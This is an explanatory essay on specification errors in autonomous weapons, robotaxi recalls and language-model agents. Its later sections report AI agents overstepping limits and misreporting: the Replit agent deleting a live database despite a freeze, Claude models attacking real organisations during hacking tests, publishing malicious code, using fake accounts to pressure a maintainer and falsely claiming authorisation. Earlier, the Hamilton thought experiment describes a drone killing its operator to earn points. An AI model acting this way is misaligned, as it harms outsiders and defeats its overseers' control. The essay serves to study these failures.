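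Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's report, sets out the evidence that the drone was autonomous. The drone had a camera but no antenna, and it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. This rules out a pilot using radio, but the drone could still have been flying to stored coordinates, as some older models do. The computer and the terrain images do not rule that out either, because a drone could use both for navigation alone.

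The code listing target types is much better evidence of what the drone could do, since a drone that only flies to coordinates has no use for it. But the code does not show what the drone did in its last seconds. Because the drone crashed short of the station, the point of impact does not reveal which object it had selected, or whether it had selected one yet.

The account also comes almost entirely from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two similar drones that had survived largely intact, and the company confirmed from photographs that their computers were Nvidia products. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

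If the investigators are right, the operators sent the drone to attack a petrol station in a city, so most of this was not a specification error. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing these drones on fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as on military recruitment centres. A drone that worked perfectly would have hit a tank of propane and could easily have killed people there. If the station was civilian, the operators were wrong to target it, but the target definition matched what they wanted, and better code would only have made the attack more reliable.

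The crash into the wall looks like a failure of navigation or control, unless the planned route was too low. Either way, the crash explains why these three people died rather than others closer to the tanks.

The remaining possibility is that a restriction was missing. Meduza and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) both describe types of object the drone was trained to attack, but neither mentions a restriction on attacking when people are nearby. If the operators wanted to spare bystanders, omitting that restriction was a specification error. If they did not care, the specification matched their intention and omitted only what the law required.

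Such a condition probably would not have saved anyone on 6 July. The victims were beside a building that the drone was trying to pass, and a check for people around the propane tanks might not have covered them. A drone that breaks off its attack also still carries explosives and must come down somewhere. Its designers would have to specify where, and how to disarm it, just as the designers of a driverless car have to specify where it should pull over.

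### A map drawn by people

In January 2026, a drone at a test range in Sweden found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. InternetUA identifies the drone as BAE Systems' ALMA, running Scaleout's software. People defined and started the mission. They kept a communications link open throughout and a pilot ready, who did not have to intervene. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

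Scaleout's own account doesn't mention a map boundary or a condition about bystanders. It may describe a different flight, since the aircraft (the Airolit S1) and the targets (missile-launcher, command and radar vehicles) are different.

A search boundary excludes all objects outside it, whatever they look like. If the classifier mistakes a school bus outside the boundary for an armoured vehicle, the drone will not attack the bus, provided it has the bus's position right. This is a large advantage because the software has fewer chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly selects one in every thousand civilian vehicles it sees, we should expect five wrongful selections in a district with 5,000 civilian vehicles, but only 0.02 in a zone with 20.

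But the boundary does not protect anyone inside it, including people in an ambulance that drives through, a crew that has surrendered, or a farmer who arrives after planners drew it. Fragments from an explosion can also cross the boundary, so planners need to draw it some distance inside the area they consider safe to attack, with a further margin for errors in the drone's position.

Under Jackson's relation, the boundary meets the requirement to spare civilians only under the domain assumption that no civilians are inside it. Staff at a test range can make that assumption true by closing the gates, but in a city it is nearly always false. The Zaporizhzhia drone also had a tight geographical limit, in the sense that its operators had sent it to a single petrol station.

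### Patching a goal one rule at a time

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that attacked its own operator. Proto Thema's *US Air Force AI drone killed operator, attacked comms towers in simulation* (2023), like many other reports, presented the attack as something that had happened in a simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken, that the scenario was a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

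In the story, the drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but its operator sometimes told it not to attack one. It killed the operator because those orders kept it from earning points. The designers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

Suppose there are 100 sites, each worth one point, and the operator refuses permission to attack 20 of them. The drone scores 80 points if it receives the refusals and 100 if it doesn't, so any way of avoiding them gains it 20 points. A penalty for killing the operator discourages only one of those ways. If attacking the tower were penalized too, the drone might switch off its own receiver or attack before a refusal could arrive. The designers would have to think of every method and set each penalty above 20 points.

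Changing how the drone earns points works better. If it scores only for sites the operator has approved, silencing the operator would lower its score. The story also depends on the drone attacking unless told otherwise. A weapon that cannot fire without approval would gain nothing by killing its operator, although it might still gain by making a doubtful target look like a clear one.

Nobody built the drone, so the story is not evidence that real weapons behave this way. A trained system could discover the strategy only if its simulator included an operator and a tower that it could destroy, and if it tried destroying them often enough to learn that doing so increased its reward. The story does show why penalizing one bad action does not remove the incentive behind it.

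A 2025 paper describes a hypothetical weapon that attacks loud noises. Loudness is a proxy for gunfire, so the weapon would also attack thunder, fireworks, roadworks and a car backfiring. If its designers added an exception for each, it would still attack sources they hadn't thought of, such as a bird-scaring cannon on a farm. The exceptions would also protect real targets, because an enemy could fire during a thunderstorm or set off fireworks first.

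These patches fail for a different reason from the ones in Hamilton's story. The drone in the story searches for ways around each new rule. The noise weapon keeps attacking loud noises in the same simple way, and its patches fail because innocent noises that nobody listed keep occurring. Making the drone less capable would therefore help, but the same change would do nothing for the noise weapon.

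A narrow target definition is safer than a broad one with exceptions. Harpy is a real weapon that, like the noise weapon, attacks the source of a signal, but few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar. Even so, Harpy cannot detect from the signal who is standing next to the radar.

### Can encoded limits make such weapons lawful?

Some experts told Kramer that future weapons should be required to have AI, because an artillery shell or unguided bomb falls without detecting what it is about to hit, while a drone with a camera can make a decision first. The comparison is fair, but the drone has this advantage only if its specification includes rules for responding to what it detects. A drone trained to find propane tanks, with no instruction about people, can aim more accurately than a shell but is no better at holding back when people are near the target.

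Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, proposed supplying the missing instruction through an "ethical governor", a separate component that compares each proposed attack with encoded prohibitions and blocks any that breaks one. He also argued that robots might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, since they don't act out of fear or revenge. The governor is a hard constraint, but it can only apply prohibitions that somebody has managed to turn into a test on the robot's data.

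Opponents say this cannot be done. Rights groups similarly told Kramer that autonomous systems leave robots to interpret international law when deciding what is a legitimate target. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that distinction, proportionality and precaution require human judgement as well as fast data processing. It adds that when AI selects and attacks targets on its own, commanders remain legally responsible, but it becomes harder to reconstruct who made the decision and how they understood the risks.

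Much of the disagreement is about when a person has to exercise that judgement. An artillery officer judges an attack before firing and cannot change the shell's course afterwards, and nobody thinks this makes artillery unlawful in itself. An officer who launches an autonomous drone into a small area for a short time is in much the same position, but the officer's judgement becomes less reliable the longer the drone searches.

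Suppose a commander confirms that a zone is empty of civilians, and that civilians then arrive at random, on average once every ten hours. The probability that at least one has arrived after t hours is

1 − e^(−t/10)

This comes to 2% after ten minutes, 10% after an hour and 45% after six hours. On a street where somebody arrives every six minutes on average, it reaches 81% after ten minutes.

Encoded limits can do most of what is needed to keep an autonomous weapon to lawful targets when the target is military by nature, few civilians are nearby, and the weapon operates for a short period. A warship at sea is the clearest example. The limits are much less effective in a city, or against people, whose status can change when they drop a rifle. The International Committee of the Red Cross drew a similar distinction in 2021, when it recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or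 behave unpredictably, and restricting the rest by type of target, area, duration and the presence of civilians.

Small Wars Journal notes that no binding international law deals specifically with these weapons, although the UN has called for a ban and the general law of war applies. Ukraine's own rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone-maker, wants those rules changed. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

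The Pentagon set out US policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the circumstances. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, despite a common belief that it does.

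The directive is more definite about operating restrictions. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operators intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Developers must test it in realistic conditions and test it again after changes, including those due to machine learning. Retesting matters for a system like Scaleout's, whose makers say they can send new recognition models to entire swarms without manual intervention.

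Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The exemptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attack, a description that fits Patriot. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

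## What do robotaxi recalls show about decision rules and limits?

Errors in robotaxis (driverless taxis) are easier to study than errors in weapons because US companies must report safety defects to NHTSA, which publishes the reports. Most of the recent robotaxi reports concern Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo's cars operate at Level 4, so nobody inside has to watch the road while the car is within its operational design domain.

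A robotaxi recall usually means a software or map update, not a trip to a workshop. Waymo owns every affected car and makes the update itself, sometimes weeks before it files the recall report. The recall count includes every vehicle running the software, though only a few may have shown the fault.

### A car that slowed for floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The road was in San Antonio, Texas, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*. Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. In the report, which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo described the defect as a tendency to "slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads.

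The fault seems to have been in the decision rule, because the car's sensors detected the water and the car slowed down, but not enough. If detection had failed, the car would have entered the water at its normal speed.

Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank, however, so the diagnosis is an inference. If the programmers had specified a stop and a bug prevented it, the error was in the code. The car may also have underestimated the depth, because a camera image of water doesn't show the road beneath it, and Waymo's phrase "potentially untraversable" covers anything from a remote chance to a near certainty that the road is impassable.

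With the depth uncertain, a designer has to choose how likely deep water must be before the car stops. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, L the harm of driving into deep water, and K the harm of stopping for water the car could have crossed. Stopping is better when

pL > (1 − p)K, or p > K / (K + L)

If driving into deep water is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever it estimates the chance of deep water to be above 1%. If the designer instead treats driving into deep water as only 4 times as bad, the threshold is 20%, and a car that estimates a 10% chance drives on.

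Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, because the car behind may not stop. This might explain why the defect affected only faster roads, but it would not justify a very different rule. If a needless stop is five times as bad there, the threshold rises from 1% to about 5%. Slowing down is a sensible first response because it gives the sensors more time, but it helps only if the car can still stop once it has a better estimate.

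### A restriction that waits for a flood alert

On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its fleet away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. This narrowed the cars' approved scope of operation, in effect their operational design domain. As far as the filing shows, Waymo did not change how the cars themselves responded to water.

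A month later, on 20 May, floodwater stranded a Waymo car in Atlanta before there was any official flood alert. Suppose a company closes an area to its cars only after an alert, and a storm floods an underpass there like this:

| Minutes after heavy rain begins | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 | The underpass becomes impassable |
| 40 | Forecasters issue a flood alert |
| 42 | The company closes the area to its cars |
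| 45 | The last car already in the area leaves |

The underpass is impassable for 20 minutes, but cars can still reach it. If one car arrives every four minutes, five will reach the flooded section, and their safety depends on what each car does when it detects the water.

The company could close the area half an hour sooner, when forecasters predict heavy rain, and clear the underpass by minute 15. But most heavy rain does not flood roads. If one such forecast in 20 is followed by a flood, the company would suspend service unnecessarily 19 times for each flood it avoided. Maps don't solve the problem either, because a blocked drain can flood a road that has never flooded before.

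The restriction therefore reduces how often cars meet floodwater, but they still need a rule that makes them stop when they encounter it. A hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a design could cause harm, would cover what happens when the alert is late. The latest official statement on a permanent fix, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dates from 11 May 2026, before the Atlanta incident. In it, the agency recorded the final remedy as still under development and told Waymo to describe it in an amended filing.

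### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's next recall, in June 2026, covered 3,871 cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The first cause is an error in the decision rule, and the second is an error in sensing.

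In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs that they did not recognise. This was a detection failure, but the closures were also missing from the cars' maps. The highway authorities had planned the closures in advance, so if somebody had added them to the maps, the cars could have avoided the ramps without reading the signs.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo gave both explanations for this group and did not say how many cars each applied to. Where priorities were at fault, the cones were in effect a soft constraint, which a car would cross if it calculated that the danger in its own lane was worse. Making the cones a hard constraint would be risky, since a car may have to cross them to avoid a crash. But a hazard beside the car can justify only entering the closed lane, not driving on at speed past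 the people working there, so the cars also needed a rule for what to do once inside.

Waymo's remedy addressed all of these points. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May, began installing the software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

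The fix did not prevent eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, or three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entry into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo halted freeway trips nationwide and filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles.

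Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and said it was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). For now, its robotaxis do not use freeways. This restriction does not depend on cameras recognising a cone, and unlike the flood restriction, it does not depend on a warning. But it rules out all freeway trips to prevent errors on a small part of them.

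### Instructions that are not on the map

In one of the November incidents, the closure had no cones or signs. A police car with its lights on weaved slowly across the freeway to hold traffic back, a manoeuvre called a rolling roadblock. A Waymo car tried to overtake it and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked the way. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that his first rolling roadblock confused him, but he stayed behind it because an officer who swerves in front of traffic clearly does not want anyone to pass.

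The June remedy had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo described the improvement as applying when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. If the software followed that description, the improvement would not have applied to a rolling roadblock on an open freeway, even though cars need to respond to emergency vehicles there too.

A second November recall concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. The car may have treated the instruction as expired when it could no longer detect the officer. A person told to wait will usually keep waiting if a bus passes between them and the officer. Designers have to specify how long an instruction lasts and what cancels it, because the officer's gesture conveys neither.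 Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

### Why cars drove past stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and to stay stopped while the lights flash. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped and then drove on too soon.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Its cars had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' behavior. With that method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the path.

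Each rule is sensible on its own, but they were in the wrong order. Making way for a bus took precedence over staying still while children boarded it. Waymo had installed the rule about making way before the August release, but it caused no such trouble until then. The rule was safe only under a domain assumption, possibly never written down, that a car stopped for a school bus would never calculate that it was blocking one. A change to the prediction software made that assumption false, although nobody had edited either rule.

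The order of the rules would have been wrong even with perfect predictions. A car waiting for a bus with its lights flashing should stay where it is, even if it really is in the bus's way. The failure could also be called a prediction error, since a bus that is loading children is not trying to move. Waymo's fix changed the order of the rules, so that a car no longer moves off to make way when it should stay stopped for a bus.

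### Did the school bus fix work?

Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November 2025, but the school district in Austin, Texas, continued to record violations on its bus cameras. Accounts differ on how many violations there were, partly because their counts end on different dates.

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a 20 November letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo, gives a total of 19 violations involving stopped school buses. The lawyers had learned of three of them in the previous two days. A district spokesperson said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* that Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December. Education Week (2026) puts the number of incidents at 23 by late January.

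| Date | Total since the school year began |
|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | 16 |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 |
| 1 December 2025 | 20 |
| Late January 2026 | 23 |

On 5 November, Waymo wrote to assure the district that updates were in place, but installation began only that day and took 12 more days to finish. Five of the first 19 incidents came after that date. In one, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars still running the old software, so they are weak evidence against the fix, but they do show that the assurance was premature.

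The later increase, from 19 to 23, is better evidence that the problem continued. The first 19 accumulated at 1.5 a week, while the next four took about nine weeks, including the winter holidays. Even allowing for the holidays, the rate had fallen by more than half.

Waymo's December filing gave a lower count of 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. It included only citations that Waymo traced to the defect, whereas the district counted every violation it documented. At least seven of the district's first 19 violations therefore either brought no citation or, in Waymo's view, had another cause. Reordering two rules would not prevent violations with another cause, such as a car failing to recognise the bus's signals.

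In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency found most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update. The article still gives Austin's total as 19, the figure from the letter a year earlier, and adds six violations in Atlanta.

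Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, but the fix may still have reduced how often they happened. Waymo did not deploy the faulty release widely until mid-September 2025, so the period before the fix lasted about two months, while the period after it may have been close to a year. If 10 incidents happened in the first two months and 15 in the next 12, then 60% came after the fix, but the monthly rate fell by 75%. Outsiders cannot calculate the real rates because the agency has kept its total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the query. The same post quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. Even so, the later incidents show that the fix did not remove every cause.

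In its November letter, the district had demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. in the meantime. This operating restriction would have been easy to encode, since it needs only a clock, and it would have worked whatever the cause of the violations. It would also have taken the cars out of service for more than eight hours a day. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company maintained its software fixes had been sufficient. Waymo did restrict its cars broadly in 2026 because of floods and freeway closures, for which it had no working fix.

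### An incident caused by a remote worker

One of the January incidents had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

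This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The immediate cause was the agent's mistake. A correct answer would presumably have kept the car where it was, so the incident is not evidence that the November fix failed. It probably still counts towards the district's total of 23.

Waymo chose how much weight to give the agent's answer. A wrong "no" sends the car past children, which is far worse than the minute or so that an empty car loses to a wrong "yes". A more cautious design might require a second person to confirm a "no", or keep the car still for as long as its own cameras detect a stop arm. Either would reduce the harm from human error.

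Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning. Four passed while the Waymo car was waiting, and one followed it.

### The Cruise crash: a fallback in the wrong situation

Robotaxis usually have a fallback manoeuvre for when something goes wrong, such as stopping or pulling over. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. As a fallback, it then tried to pull over, which injured her further by dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

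Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The robotaxi then pulled over, which is usually the right response to a minor side impact because a car left in a traffic lane can cause another crash.

The first fault was in sensing, which did not work as specified. If the software had classified the collision correctly and located the pedestrian, the car would have stayed still. But the fallback also relied on nobody being under the car, and the design let the car move without checking. A human driver who had just felt an impact with a person would be expected to stop and look. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month and changed the software to keep them stationary after such a collision.

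A rule that always kept the car stationary would have helped the pedestrian, but it would be dangerous after a minor collision in a fast lane. No single fallback is safe everywhere, so the choice depends on the car's estimate of its situation, which may be least reliable just after a crash. One way to handle this is to require stronger evidence for the action that would do more harm if it were a mistake. At low speed on a city street, blocking a lane for a few minutes does far less harm than moving with someone trapped beneath the car, so the car should need strong evidence that moving is safe.

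Cruise made the consequences worse by not giving regulators a full account of the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### The overall crash record

Waymo usually responds to criticism of individual incidents by pointing to its overall record. In September 2026, it said its cars were involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats. After the school bus incidents, its safety chief cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or about 92% fewer (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*).

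These are the company's own comparisons, and they depend on matching its driving with similar human driving. A fleet that mostly uses city streets has to be compared with people on city streets, where they crash more often per mile than on freeways. Restrictions also complicate the match, because cars that stay parked during storms avoid some of the most dangerous miles that people drive. Still, the cars have probably had far fewer serious crashes per mile than people would have had, because only a very poor match could account for the entire 95% reduction.

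The record is less informative about deaths. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about 2 million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles. At that autumn pace, the fleet would have needed most of a year to cover the distance over which human drivers average one death.

Robotaxis can also be much safer than human drivers on average and still follow a bad decision rule. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over some distance and robotaxis would have 5. If a wrong rule about floodwater adds one, the robotaxis have 6, which is still 94% fewer. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver should care mostly about that 94%, but an engineer deciding what to fix should care that one rule causes a sixth of the robotaxis' crashes.

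So far these errors have caused little physical harm. The San Antonio car was empty, and Waymo reported no collisions from either the school bus defect or the closed-lane incidents in its November recall. The manual traffic recall did follow a collision. In a separate case on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, so it is too early to attribute that crash to a rule.

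Robotaxi errors also differ from human ones because every car in a fleet can have the same wrong rule, whereas human drivers vary. This is why seven Waymo cars could enter closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day. The shared software also lets Waymo correct every car quickly, as it did when it restricted the whole fleet on the day of the San Antonio flood. Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars. If a fleet of that size had entered closed freeway lanes at the current fleet's rate per car between 1 October and 9 November 2026, there would have been about 49 incidents instead of 11.

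## Do software agents built on language models make the same errors?

Waymo could fix its school bus rule by reordering two rules, because both were written in code. A software agent built on a language model receives most of its rules as sentences. It reads its task, writes a command, reads the result and writes the next command, sometimes for thousands of steps.

An agent's specification has three parts. The *instruction* is text, such as the developer's standing directions and the user's request. *Training* supplies limits that nobody repeats in each instruction, such as not attacking strangers. *Permissions* are the accounts, files and network connections that determine what the agent's commands can do. Different people usually set these parts, so they can conflict. A user might write "don't touch the customer records" to an agent whose account can delete them.

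If an agent's account lacks permission to delete records, the agent cannot delete them, whatever it reads. An instruction not to delete them only makes deletion less likely, because the model generates each command from all the text in its context, and the instruction is one part of that text. A written limit therefore works more like a penalty than a hard constraint, although nobody chose the size of the penalty or can look it up.

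### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his approval. On the ninth day of the project, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

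Lemkin posted the exchange that followed, in which the agent wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results and had run a command without permission. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, since a model produces it afterwards and may not have access to the real reason. The agent also wrote that the deletion could not be reversed, but Lemkin recovered the data.

Replit's agent deleted the database despite Lemkin's instruction to ask before making changes. The code freeze arguably covered only the program, but this instruction also covered its data. Unlike the lift, which could not read its caretaker's notice about the fifth floor, the agent could read the instruction and later acknowledged it.

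The agent disobeyed an instruction when it deleted the database, which by itself is not a specification error. But the product as a whole did have one, because nobody had encoded the restriction and the agent did its development work with access to the live database. Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the deletion should never have been possible. He announced two changes that would limit the agent through its permissions instead of its instructions: an automatic separation between development and live databases, and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

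### Claude models that were told the internet was simulated

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

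A further search found a fourth incident. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers seven runs by four models. None of the prompts listed the systems in scope.

In Jackson's relation, the requirement R was to find the flag without harming outsiders, but the specification S included only finding the flag. The domain assumption A, that the model could not reach anything real, was supposed to protect outsiders. The missing list did no damage while A held. Once A failed, nothing in the prompt ruled out attacking an outsider, and the prompt had also presented the false assumption to the model as fact.

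Anthropic's September assessment found two faults in the models themselves. Their reasoning was biased towards whatever reading of the evidence justified continuing, and they pursued the task recklessly. In July, the company had leaned towards the view that the false briefing mostly explained the incidents, and had described them as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that judgement in September, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

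In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security firms that examine new software in isolation. The model then entered a security company's live database. Throughout the run, its written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation.

To check whether the model could have recognized that the system was real, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action from the run, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment about roughly 1% of them.

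Some of that difference is reasonable. An employee who has been told about a fire drill will also take the smell of smoke less seriously. But enough evidence should outweigh a briefing. Suppose the briefing makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each new sign is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs would multiply the odds of the real internet by 2⁷, or 128, making it the more likely explanation. The signs in the run were not fully independent, since an elaborate simulation could produce many of them, but there were hundreds.

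Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. Almost none did by the time it published the software, even though there had been many more signs that the internet was real.

Mythos 5's actions did not depend much on what it wrote about its surroundings. Anthropic edited the results just before the model committed to its plan, so that the internet looked more real. The share of replays in which the model mentioned that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

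Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently in the same kind of test. After a long search for the flag, it found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In its reasoning, the model described the company's website as real and its users as real people, but still treated the company as part of the exercise. It then downloaded and altered user records. When Anthropic stopped the run and asked whether the model was authorised, the model answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had authorised it, the model always conceded that its actions were not permitted.

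This is closer to an ordinary specification error than the Mythos 5 case, because a list of permitted systems would have given the model what it lacked. It is still not purely a specification error, because even without such a list, a careful human tester who came across a real company's customer records would stop and ask.

A third model, which Anthropic uses internally for research, attacked outside systems but stopped when it recognised a real company's name. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from the same moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would still be attacking after 120 actions in about half of the runs. If the chances are not independent, it might never stop in some runs.

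Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar events and found no others as severe. It considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack and the company's usual safeguards, which these tests lacked, are running.

### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident the same month. It had deliberately connected its test to the internet so that agents could download tools. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5, which performed 43 runs in all. The tenth was by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

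In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to leave outsiders alone. It explained that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Some prompts were also misconfigured, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. But the agent also went outside those limits in other runs, where it had what it needed to solve the challenge within them.

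So a restriction was missing here too. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) examines whether supplying the missing information would have prevented the attack. It defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report the underlying experiments in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

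The experiments used the summaries that agents write during long tasks. When a run exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once, the software has the model summarise its progress and continue from the summary. The agent is then rewriting part of its own specification and can introduce errors. In the real run, the summary had used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and surroundings.

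Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced the misleading words with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. The model continued from each version in a simulation with no internet access.

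With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it only prepared a further step. The additions did change what it wrote when asked. With about four in place, it usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five of the six other models tested also attacked in circumstances where, asked separately, they stated that attacking would cause harm. For some of the models, this gap between actions and answers was smaller or absent when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real.

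The researchers also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, all of which favoured carrying on. One was that the project contained an instructions file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. Another was that a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise.

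### Would clearer instructions have been enough?

The two investigations tried adding different kinds of text when a model was about to act against an outsider, or was already doing so.

| Model and test | Text added | Runs in which it continued |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | A record showing that the target was an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
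| Opus 4.7, Anthropic | A message to the model prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic | A reminder of which systems were in scope, as the latest message | 10% |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 60% |
| Mythos 5, AISI | 16 additions indicating that the target was real and unconnected | 100% |
| Mythos 5, AISI | The same 16 additions and an explicit order not to attack | 12% |

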